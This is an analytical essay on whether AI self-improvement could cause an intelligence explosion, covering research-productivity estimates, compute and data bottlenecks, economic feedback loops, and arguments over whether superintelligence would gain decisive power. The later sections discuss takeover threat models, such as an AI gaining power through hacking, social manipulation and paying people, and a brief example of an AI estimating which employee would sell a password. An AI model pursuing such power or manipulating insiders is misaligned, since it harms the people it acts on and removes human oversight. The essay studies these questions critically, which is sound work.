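No one has directly measured how much research effort each index point adds. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly by comparing two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that using Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. A rate of 15%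 per point would require a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers, also based on self-reports, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. Speeding up people's tasks also increases total research effort by a smaller factor, because research needs computing power as well as labour. And the two numbers in the comparison come from different models, since the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier system, while the 16 points are Opus 4.8's lead.

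These problems mostly suggest that 9% is an overestimate, but averaging over the whole period could hide a recent increase. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the figure would be 19% for those eight. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be growing, because early chatbots could do much less for a researcher than today's coding systems can. The 9% is therefore evidence that the feedback did not sustain an acceleration between early 2025 and mid-2026, but weaker evidence about the next few points. In a note published by METR, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

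Another method in the paper multiplies the extra AI labour that one index point is worth by the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems to do research. It doesn't depend on asking people how productive they feel. The method uses the spending share because a company that spends efficiently will spend more on an input the more its research depends on it. Older estimates imply a value of about 0.15 to 0.3 for the extra labour per point. If AI labour took up a fifth of research spending, each point would add 3% to 6% to research effort.

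To reach the 15% threshold by this method, AI labour would have to make up about half of all research spending, even at the higher value of 0.3. At 0.15, even spending the whole research budget on AI labour wouldn't be enough. The older estimates may be out of date, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on the spending share. OpenAI's 100-fold increase doesn't reveal the share either, although any share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less.

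A company could get a better estimate by randomly assigning an older model to some research teams and a newer one to others, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues recommend a trial of this kind because it would measure how extra capability affects research without relying on people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that AI is already speeding up the company's AI development. It defines recursive self-improvement more strictly than usual, as a system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says "we are not there yet". According to Fortune (2026), the post reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025.

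These figures are self-reported, and the amount of code is a poor measure of research. A researcher who can get code with almost no effort will probably ask for more of it, including code for experiments that were not worth the trouble before. If research productivity really had risen eightfold over the same 16 index points, the gain would be about 14% per point, just below the threshold. The feedback's apparent distance from the threshold therefore depends heavily on how much of the additional code advances the research.

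Choosing what to work on may be a better test of research ability. Cunningham and colleagues cite another result from Anthropic's post, a comparison of Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is also Anthropic's own evaluation, and making one good decision is easier than directing a project for months.

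Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI carries out. According to its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings warrant caution because Anthropic's own models made them, in effect grading work by systems like themselves.

Even if we knew exactly what share of the work AI leads, we would not know how much faster the research goes. Rapid automation can have only a modest effect on overall speed. Suppose that 26% of the work on a project took no time, and the other 74% took as long as before. If the tasks had to be done one after another, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since AI might also speed up the work that people still lead, or smaller, since AI takes time too. In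 its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. Because people direct the research, the claim is evidence about how strong the feedback loop is now, but it doesn't settle whether AI could keep the loop going by itself.

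### A test by outsiders

Laboratories have an interest in how their systems appear, so independent tests are especially useful. Most existing tests either give AI systems narrow tasks that a program can check or submit AI-written papers to peer review, which is overstretched and depends partly on luck. Kirgis and colleagues designed the test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* to avoid these problems. AI agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

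The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The questions came from unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The graders had worked on the questions themselves, so they knew them unusually well but may have favoured their own approach.

The test can explain how engineers might report large gains while research as a whole speeds up much less. If AI does the engineering but people still have to find the promising ideas, the human part takes up a growing share of the time. Self-sustaining acceleration can still begin while people are contributing, but the gain from each additional index point then depends on whether the next systems get better at finding ideas or only at carrying them out.

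The index doesn't separate these abilities. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, at 166, and leads on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. The 15% threshold treats a point gained mainly through mathematics as equal to one gained through software engineering, though the former might do less for AI research.

### Extending the trend

Many forecasts leave out the feedback loop. They assume that a measure of AI capability that has grown steadily will keep growing at the same rate, and predict when it will reach some higher level. This argument also needs the premise that the higher level would be enough for superintelligence, or at least for AI to take over AI research.

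METR's time horizon, the usual example, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more.

The forecast for when the horizon would reach a month of full-time work shifts by about a year depending on whether the trend is measured from 2019 or 2024. Suppose the horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so reaching it takes 3.4 more doublings. In METR's January data, the doubling time is 89 days measured from 2024, which gives a date around January 2027. Measured from 2019, it is about 196 days, which gives a date around January 2028.

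METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so it can't yet check which forecast is doing better. Succeeding half the time on well-specified tasks is also different from doing a month of research, which requires noticing when the original question was a bad one. Longer horizons are good evidence that AI systems are becoming more useful to researchers, but a one-month horizon would not mean that superintelligence had arrived.

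The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen more steadily. Epoch estimates that the best systems have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index rises by roughly the same amount each time developers multiply their effective computing power by the same factor, so a straight line on the index represents exponential growth in effective computing power.

Growth in these inputs is enough to explain the trend without any acceleration from self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency roughly threefold. At 0.065 index points for each 1% increase in either, the two together would raise the index by 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than it rose. The comparison is rough, since companies have published little about their computing power since 2024. But anyone who takes the index's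 rise as evidence of strong feedback has to show that it would continue at this rate if computing power stopped growing.

Epoch found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. At that point, nearly a year before the release of Claude Code, AI was doing little AI research, so feedback from AI to AI research is unlikely to have started the speedup.

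### A curve that ended in infinity

The 1960 population model that Thorstad cites shows how far a good fit can mislead. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot found a formula that matched estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *t* is the year. It gives about 1.5 billion people for 1900 and 2.8 billion for 1960, both fairly close to the true numbers. The population becomes infinite when *t* reaches 2026.87. They named their paper after the date, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. For early October 2026, the formula gives more than a trillion people. There are a little over 8 billion.

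The formula implies that population grows at a rate roughly proportional to its own square, which is the growth equation with a returns exponent of about 2. The formula fitted the past for a good reason, since the loop between population and technology in Jones's account could produce such growth. For most of history, food supply limited population, so better technology led to more people.

That link weakened once technology made people richer. Parents in richer countries had fewer children, although they could have afforded to feed more, and the world's population growth rate began to fall within a decade of the paper's publication. Technology kept improving but no longer increased the population at the same rate. No one could have seen this in the population figures up to 1960, because the link had mostly held during that period.

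The feedback loop in AI research differs from the one in population growth. Parents may decide to have fewer children as they get richer, but a company that earns more from AI has a reason to buy more chips. Still, the loop depends on better algorithms continuing to produce better researchers, and on those researchers continuing to find better algorithms. Either step could later weaken without any sign of it in past growth.

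## Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and scarce resources

A feedback loop can also weaken when an input runs short. AI research uses computing power, electricity, data, experiments and money, so an intelligence explosion requires either that the supply of these inputs grows fast enough or that AI systems can keep improving without much more of them. People who expect a software-only explosion believe that better algorithms alone could take AI far beyond human level on a fixed stock of chips.

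*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three loops: AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives judgement-based estimates of the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production, the loop with the best odds, also depends most on mines, factories and power stations.

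### Why ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish swim near the surface and bite easily, but the rest are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. Drug research seems to have followed this pattern. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one.

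His main example is chip research, where effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, according to Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). He also cites this rise against Bostrom.

Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face this problem too, because it is "a feature of problems, not agents". He grants that they would have one advantage, since human researchers have to learn more and more before they can add anything new, and machines are good at storing knowledge. But the easy discoveries will be gone for machines too, and even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

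Thorstad is right that research has diminishing returns, but total progress also depends on how much research is done. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the loop behind Ord's "labour explosion", in which better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Thorstad allows for this reply in a footnote, where he says that his claim concerns how much a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI can supply.

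An eighteenfold rise in research effort over 43 years is about 7% a year. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If all of that capacity ran AI researchers, their number would rise eighteenfold in under two and a half years, even without better algorithms. Their useful output would rise less than eighteenfold, because they would duplicate one another's efforts and have to wait for one another's results.

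Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet hardware capacity doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. The same ratio is 0.25 for the US economy and 0.83 for Stockfish, so chip research was unusually productive. That record supports an explosion only if chips can keep improving in the same way, which is doubtful for physical reasons.

### The slowest step

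Adding researchers doesn't help with a step they can't speed up. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, nine for writing code and analysing results and one for waiting while a model trains. If AI made the first nine weeks' work instantaneous, the project would still take a week, so it would be only ten times faster. If AI made that work ten times faster instead, the project would be only about five times faster. Thorstad uses the same nine-to-one proportions, which he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, to argue that a single bottleneck is enough to slow self-improvement.

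This argument implies a limit on the speed of progress, not on how far it can go. A research field that moved ten times faster for several decades could still end up with superintelligence. The tenth of the work that AI can't speed up may also shrink. If researchers learned to get the same information from a training run of less than a day, the limit would rise from tenfold to roughly a hundredfold. For progress to keep accelerating, the part that AI can't speed up has to keep shrinking.

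*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this idea into a model of research. In the model, better technology lets AI do more research with each unit of computing power and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. These two effects aren't interchangeable, because the tasks depend on one another. A system that needs only a millionth of the computing power for its own tasks may still have to wait for a human to choose the next experiment.

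### Substitutes and complements

The slowest-step argument assumes that nothing can replace the slow step, but in practice one input can often partly replace another. A bakery can use a mixing machine instead of some of its bakers, so the machine and the bakers are substitutes. Dough and oven space are closer to complements, because once the ovens are full, more dough doesn't produce more bread.

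AI research needs both thinking and experiments, and experiments need computing power. If thinking can replace experiments, because researchers design better ones or need fewer of them, millions of AI researchers could make rapid progress on the existing chips. If it can't, they will spend most of their time waiting. Economists often express this with the formula

*F* = [*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

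Here *F* is effective research effort, *K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is labour, human or artificial. The weight *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the relative importance of computing power, and *ρ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. A more common measure is the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). The inputs are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

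When the inputs are complements, *ρ* is negative, so *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows. *F* therefore approaches *γ*^(1/*ρ*) × *K*, which no amount of labour can exceed. For example, if *γ* is ½ and *ρ* is −1, research effort can at most double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when AI researchers could cause an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. In terms of Jones's model, where *λ* is the exponent for research effort and *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find, the conditions are:

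- If labour and computing power are substitutes, *λ* has to be greater than *β*.
- If *σ* is exactly 1, (1 − *γ*) × *λ* has to be greater than *β*.
- If they are complements, *β* has to be below zero, so ideas have to get easier to find.

If the last condition held, a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition fairly implausible. With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* at 0.5, progress accelerates if the inputs are substitutes. But even in the middle case, where *σ* is 1, progress fades if computing power has a weight of one half, because the left side falls to 0.35.

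### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace staff with it will buy much more of it. If the price of computing power fell by 1% relative to wages and companies responded by using 2% more of it per employee, *σ* would be 2. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

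The baseline estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so the inputs look like strong substitutes. When *K* is measured by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, instead of by computing power, the estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow values below zero, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

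Both results come from the same history. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if the two were substitutes. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them. Which estimate is relevant depends on whether AI research needs experiments near the size of the largest models or whether small ones are enough.

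The data are too weak to decide. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio was constant, because every observation would be off by the same factor. But if the true ratio changed over the years, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be wrong. The second is especially fragile because the assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in every year.

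The baseline estimate isn't robust either. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently. They say their checks give similar results, but 0.89 would indicate complements rather than substitutes. They also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive.

### Would computing power become a limit early or late?

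Even if labour and computing power are complements, software progress could speed up a great deal before computing power limits it. Tom Davidson argues this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note. He was replying to critics at Epoch AI, who had cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. At that elasticity, unlimited AI labour could make software progress only about six times faster.

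The table shows how much faster progress would be if AI multiplied research labour while computing power stayed the same. The figures use the formula above, with equal weights on labour and computing power, and leave out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 100,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
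| 0.71 | 3.9 times | 4.9 times | 5.5 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 10 times | 20 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 32 times | 316 times | No limit |

Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. Estimates from other industries usually come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, so applying them to a thousandfold change is a huge extrapolation. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And they mostly cover short periods, but companies that have time can reorganise to use a new balance of inputs, and AI researchers might do this in days.

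Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, not computing power. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A critic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer of these large experiments because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. This is good evidence against the near-zero elasticity in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

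His remaining argument relies more on intuition. He finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, which rules out most of the economic estimates. He bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers, who have no experience with such a workforce.

The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight *γ*, which Forethought's note treats as less important. With an elasticity of 0.83, giving computing power a weight of two thirds instead of one half lowers the ceiling from 32 times to less than 8. If companies spend efficiently, the weights should match their current shares of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put computing power and other costs at about two thirds. The estimate is only a rough guide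 because it covers more than experiments, but a ceiling below 10 times is not obviously absurd.

"Late" is also relative, since in the table, reducing the elasticity from 1 to 0.83 already cuts the speed by two thirds when labour has grown a thousandfold. Davidson himself is cautious, giving a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

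A low ceiling on research speed would still allow a large burst of progress. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency initially grows at a rate of 50% a year, that *β* is 0.5, and that AI immediately makes research 32 times faster but never more. Efficiency would grow 81-fold in the first year, 3.6-fold in the second and 2.2-fold in the third. Growth would slow after the initial burst rather than keep accelerating. The burst might still be enough for superintelligence, but nobody knows how much efficiency that requires.

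### Chips and electricity

Chips could limit how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it progresses. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic improvements have helped large systems more than small ones. In pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data, efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Some apparent progress in algorithms may therefore depend on having more chips.

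They illustrate the extreme case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is algorithmic quality and *T* is training computing power. If *T* is 10, improving *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Improving *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the chips can't use the better algorithms. Doubling *T* to 20 would then raise capability to 400. If AI worked like this, a software-only explosion would stop at a fixed level, however many AI researchers took part.

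Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large systems because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have had a reason to look for algorithms that suit small systems. The evidence so far doesn't show whether algorithms for small systems are inherently limited or whether researchers haven't tried hard enough to find better ones.

The supply of chips can grow, but Thorstad gives physical reasons to expect the chips themselves to improve more slowly. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them into the same area makes it harder to supply power without overheating the circuit. New factories cost billions of dollars. Manufacturers could still build more chips or find a different design, because these constraints limit one way of making chips, not the number that can be made. Processors also need memory chips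 to hold a model and supply its data, so a shortage of memory can leave them idle.

For now, the supply of chips is doubling about every seven months, but the computing power used for training has grown even faster. No training run can use more chips than exist, so growth in the largest runs must eventually slow to match growth in the supply, unless runs get much longer.

Every additional chip needs electricity. If computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year while the energy needed for a calculation halved every two years, electricity use would rise about 2.3-fold a year, or tenfold in less than three years. An industry that began by using 1% of the electricity supply would need all of it within about five and a half years. A shortage of electricity would slow the growth of AI, but it would not by itself set a maximum level, because people can build more power stations and engineers can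 make chips more efficient.

Local opposition can also stop construction before electricity runs out. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that opponents blocked at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion had been cancelled over three years. Developers may be able to build elsewhere, so opposition would have to be widespread to do more than delay the supply of computing power.

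### Data and experiments

Training data could limit some abilities much more than others. A system that learns only from records of human work may run out of examples at the level it needs to reach. But a chess program can create its own games, and a theorem prover can check its own proofs. When a task has a reliable test of success, a shortage of human data slows progress only until developers find a way to generate more. The shortage could hold AI at a fixed level for much longer on tasks that lack such a test, such as judging which research question is worth ten years of work.

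Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's 2025 argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If he is right, estimates of algorithmic progress partly measure companies' growing skill at finding and filtering data. It seems that a company can gain only once from filtering an existing collection of text. Data for later training may be easier to expand, because AI systems can help design the exercises their successors learn from. There are almost no public figures on what companies spend on data.

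Software research has an advantage over most science because its experiments run on computers. Chip engineers can simulate a new design, but they eventually have to manufacture it to see whether it works. Drug and materials researchers have to wait for cells to grow or samples to react, and a more intelligent researcher can't speed up those processes. She may need fewer experiments, though, because she chooses better ones and learns more from each result.

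The need for physical experiments usually delays reaching a given level of knowledge but doesn't prevent it, unless no feasible experiment can answer the question. This need matters less for building a superintelligence than for what it could do afterwards, since an AI system could become an extraordinary programmer without testing any drugs.

### Investment

Computing power and data both cost money. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, according to figures in Cunningham and colleagues, but outside investors still fund most of the companies' spending. That spending therefore depends on what investors expect as well as what customers pay, and it could fall quickly if investors lost confidence.

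Spending also cannot grow faster than the economy forever. If an industry's spending tripled every year, it would go from 1% of economic output to all of it in a little over four years. Cunningham and colleagues call this possibility "run out of GDP". Cheaper chips would help, since the same money would buy more computing power. But once spending reached the largest share of output people were willing to give it, it could grow only as fast as the economy.

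That would slow progress rather than end it, because companies could keep buying chips at the lower rate. The size of the slowdown depends on how fast the economy grows, which AI might also change.

### Economic growth as a feedback loop

In an ordinary economy, people can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. Doubling the machines without adding workers less than doubles output, so investment alone can't keep growth accelerating. If AI could replace workers, the economy could use its output to produce more labour. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that standard economic models then often predict faster-than-exponential growth, because extra AI labour produces new ideas as well as goods. The paper also cautions that growth depends on institutions, so increasing the labour force may not be enough.

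The effect could begin with automated production instead of AI research. In a review of the economics, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth by itself. Automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone. An economy could therefore become much larger without an intelligence explosion, and could then spend much more on research that might cause one.

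In 2019, Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones reduced Good's argument to one equation with one returns parameter. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) replace that equation with a network of sectors. Advances in software, chips or the rest of the economy make research in the other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

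*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains the results for a wider audience. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, explosive growth would require automating only 13% of them, and automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate of output. Because research on hardware has had high returns, automating a task there contributes about ten times as much towards an explosion as automating a task in producing final goods. In one simulation, AI automates all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and output reaches infinity within six years.

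These thresholds assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, as in the last row of the table above, where extra AI labour can always raise output further. Davidson and colleagues state that this leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that only humans can do, which they consider important. If tasks are complements, each additional AI worker adds less, and growth gradually slows. The 13% figure therefore shows how strong the combined loops could be without bottlenecks, and doesn't measure how close the economy is to an explosion.

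Davidson and colleagues find that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if AI automates new tasks fast enough. As in the ten-week project, the part that AI can't do has to keep shrinking. Passing the threshold doesn't mean that an explosion is near, because output might take many decades to grow out of control if the loops are only just strong enough.

The economic loop appears weak at present. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. But an AI company can spend its extra revenue on chips without waiting for the whole economy to grow, as long as its demand doesn't drive up their price too much.

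## Whether great intelligence would bring godlike power

Suppose that self-improvement does lead to superintelligence. It doesn't follow that there will be an AI god that no one could resist or correct. A system could far outdo every human at nearly every intellectual task while running in a single building, with no connection to the outside world and a guard beside the power switch. To get from superintelligence to an AI god, we need three more premises:

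1. There will be a superintelligence.
2. It will be able to turn its intelligence into power over the world.
3. It will gain that power faster than people can defend themselves.
4. No rival AI will be strong enough to hold it in check.
5. Therefore, there will be an AI god.

Power is a further capacity, like Chalmers's *H*, that may or may not increase along with a self-amplifying one. Some definitions of the singularity include the gain in power, which hides the need to argue for it. Thorstad's formulation of the singularity hypothesis, for example, includes artificial agents firmly in control of human destiny. He asks for correspondingly strong evidence, but his detailed objections concern the growth of intelligence, so someone who answered them all would still have to argue for lines 2 to 4.

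### The case for the step

Bostrom calls this kind of power a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a technological lead sufficient "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Benthall, 2015, *Don't Fear the Reaper*). He expects a superintelligence to gain it through six "cognitive superpowers": strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. These are a reply to the objection that a computer program has no hands, since a program with such abilities could pay people to work for it, persuade them to help, or hack into machines and control them.

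*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum essay, objects that Bostrom changes what he means by "intelligence". If he means skill at prediction and planning, an intelligent system might still be bad at conversation or laboratory science, so it wouldn't automatically have all six superpowers. If he means mastery of essentially all human cognitive abilities, the system would very likely have the superpowers, but it is less clear that a system with such a mixture of skills could improve itself explosively.

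Superintelligence as defined here covers nearly every intellectual task, so a superintelligent system would have most of the six skills. The essay's objection then applies to an earlier step, because an explosion in programming ability might not produce a system this broad. Having a skill also doesn't guarantee success with it, since even a brilliant hacker can fail to break into a computer that isn't connected to a network.

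Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that we can predict that a superintelligence would win without knowing how. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they give the example of the chess program Stockfish 17. We can't predict its moves, because that would require us to play at least as well as it does, but we can easily predict that it will beat us. Similarly, they think that the more intelligent an AI is, the harder its individual actions are to predict, but the more certain it is to achieve its goals.

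This is a good answer to anyone who won't worry until they see a detailed plan for a takeover. But we can predict that Stockfish will win because we know a lot about chess. Both sides start with equal forces, luck plays no part, and thousands of games have shown how much skill counts. If Stockfish starts without its queen, an ordinary player can beat it, and at tic-tac-toe it could only draw against a careful child. We have no comparable record of contests between superintelligences and governments, and governments would start with control of the armies and power stations.

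Another forum post, *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, describes AlphaZero, which learned chess from scratch in less than a day and then easily beat Stockfish, the best program at the time. The post's author would bet his life savings that AlphaZero could win 100 games against the world's grandmasters before they won one, even if they chose their moves together and took a day over each. He calls this ability "godlike", but it gives AlphaZero no power away from the board, and he discusses it under the heading "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

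### Data, tools and experiments

Several of Bostrom's superpowers depend on prediction. A hacker has to predict how a network will respond, and a manipulator how a person will. Benthall argues that a system can improve its predictions only so far by redesigning itself. He models prediction with Bayes' theorem:

P(*H*|*D*) = P(*D*|*H*) × P(*H*) / P(*D*).

The left side is the probability of a hypothesis, *H*, given some data, *D*. The prior, P(*H*), is the probability of the hypothesis before considering the data. P(*D*|*H*) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(*D*) is the overall probability of the data.

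A system can improve such a prediction by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from a better prior or getting better data. But accuracy can't improve once the calculation is exact, and speed depends on the system's hardware. The prior is whatever the system believes independently of its data, so Benthall says the system has no intelligent way to improve it. That leaves data, which the system can get only by interacting with the world.

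For example, suppose that 1% of a company's employees would sell a password, and that 90% of them are heavily in debt, compared with 9% of their colleagues. An AI that learns that an employee is heavily in debt should put the chance that he would sell at about 9%. A more intelligent system with the same information should reach the same answer. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the chance to about 50%, but the AI would have to find it.

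Benthall provisionally accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, but he argues against an intelligence explosion. If recalcitrance, the effort needed for each gain in intelligence, rises linearly with intelligence, as the system's own design effort does, then intelligence eventually grows by a constant amount per year. He says this argument isn't decisive. Its main weakness is that real systems are nowhere near perfect Bayesian reasoning, which would require them to consider every hypothesis, so better algorithms could still help a great deal. Kepler, for example, discovered that planets move in ellipses by studying observations Tycho Brahe had already made. An AI with internet access could also collect far more data than any person.

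Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, but techne has improved enormously. A Roman engineer may have been as clever as a modern one, but he could not have built a radio. *Limits to Learning*, drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, similarly argues that what we call intelligence depends on accumulated data. Jebari and Lundborg add that techne varies more between people than intelligence does. They infer that machines would overtake us in techne gradually, which would give human organisations a chance to control them.

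A new AI, however, could read what people have written and use existing software within minutes. It would therefore inherit much of our techne, but not the factories, laboratories and legal authority that make so much of this knowledge useful. Jebari and Lundborg's distinction thus gives us reason to ask what an AI has access to as well as how intelligent it is.

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) denies that intelligence is a single scale on which machines could rise above us. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator beats us at arithmetic, but neither is more intelligent than we are overall. He also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so no single mind could be best at everything.

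But a system could be superintelligent even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. If it beats us at nearly every task, it is ahead of us however we weigh the tasks. Trade-offs are also less severe for a system with more resources, which could switch between specialised programs as a company assigns work to departments. Kelly's examples were narrow machines, whereas the leading models of 2026 can solve research-level mathematics problems, write software and learn unfamiliar games.

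His stronger criticism is of "thinkism", the belief that more intelligence is all we need to solve our problems. No one can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking, and physicists a thousand times as intelligent as ours would still need a particle collider. The need for experiments is a serious obstacle to an AI developing new medicines or weapons. It matters much less for hacking, persuasion or trading, where the AI can act through computers that already exist and see the results almost at once.

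### Physical limits on computing

Computers have physical limits too. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts this minimum at 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A switch in a modern computer uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, a few thousand times as much.

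The brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, the formula allows a 20-watt machine about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. (Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gives 1.6 × 10²², but his value for the limit is too low by a factor of about two.) How far this is above the brain depends on what we count as computation in a brain:

| Assumption about the brain | Bits erased per second | A 20-watt machine at the limit could do |
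|---|---|---|
| One bit for each nerve impulse | 10¹¹ | 70 billion times as much |
| 10¹⁶ calculations a second, one bit each | 10¹⁶ | 700,000 times as much |
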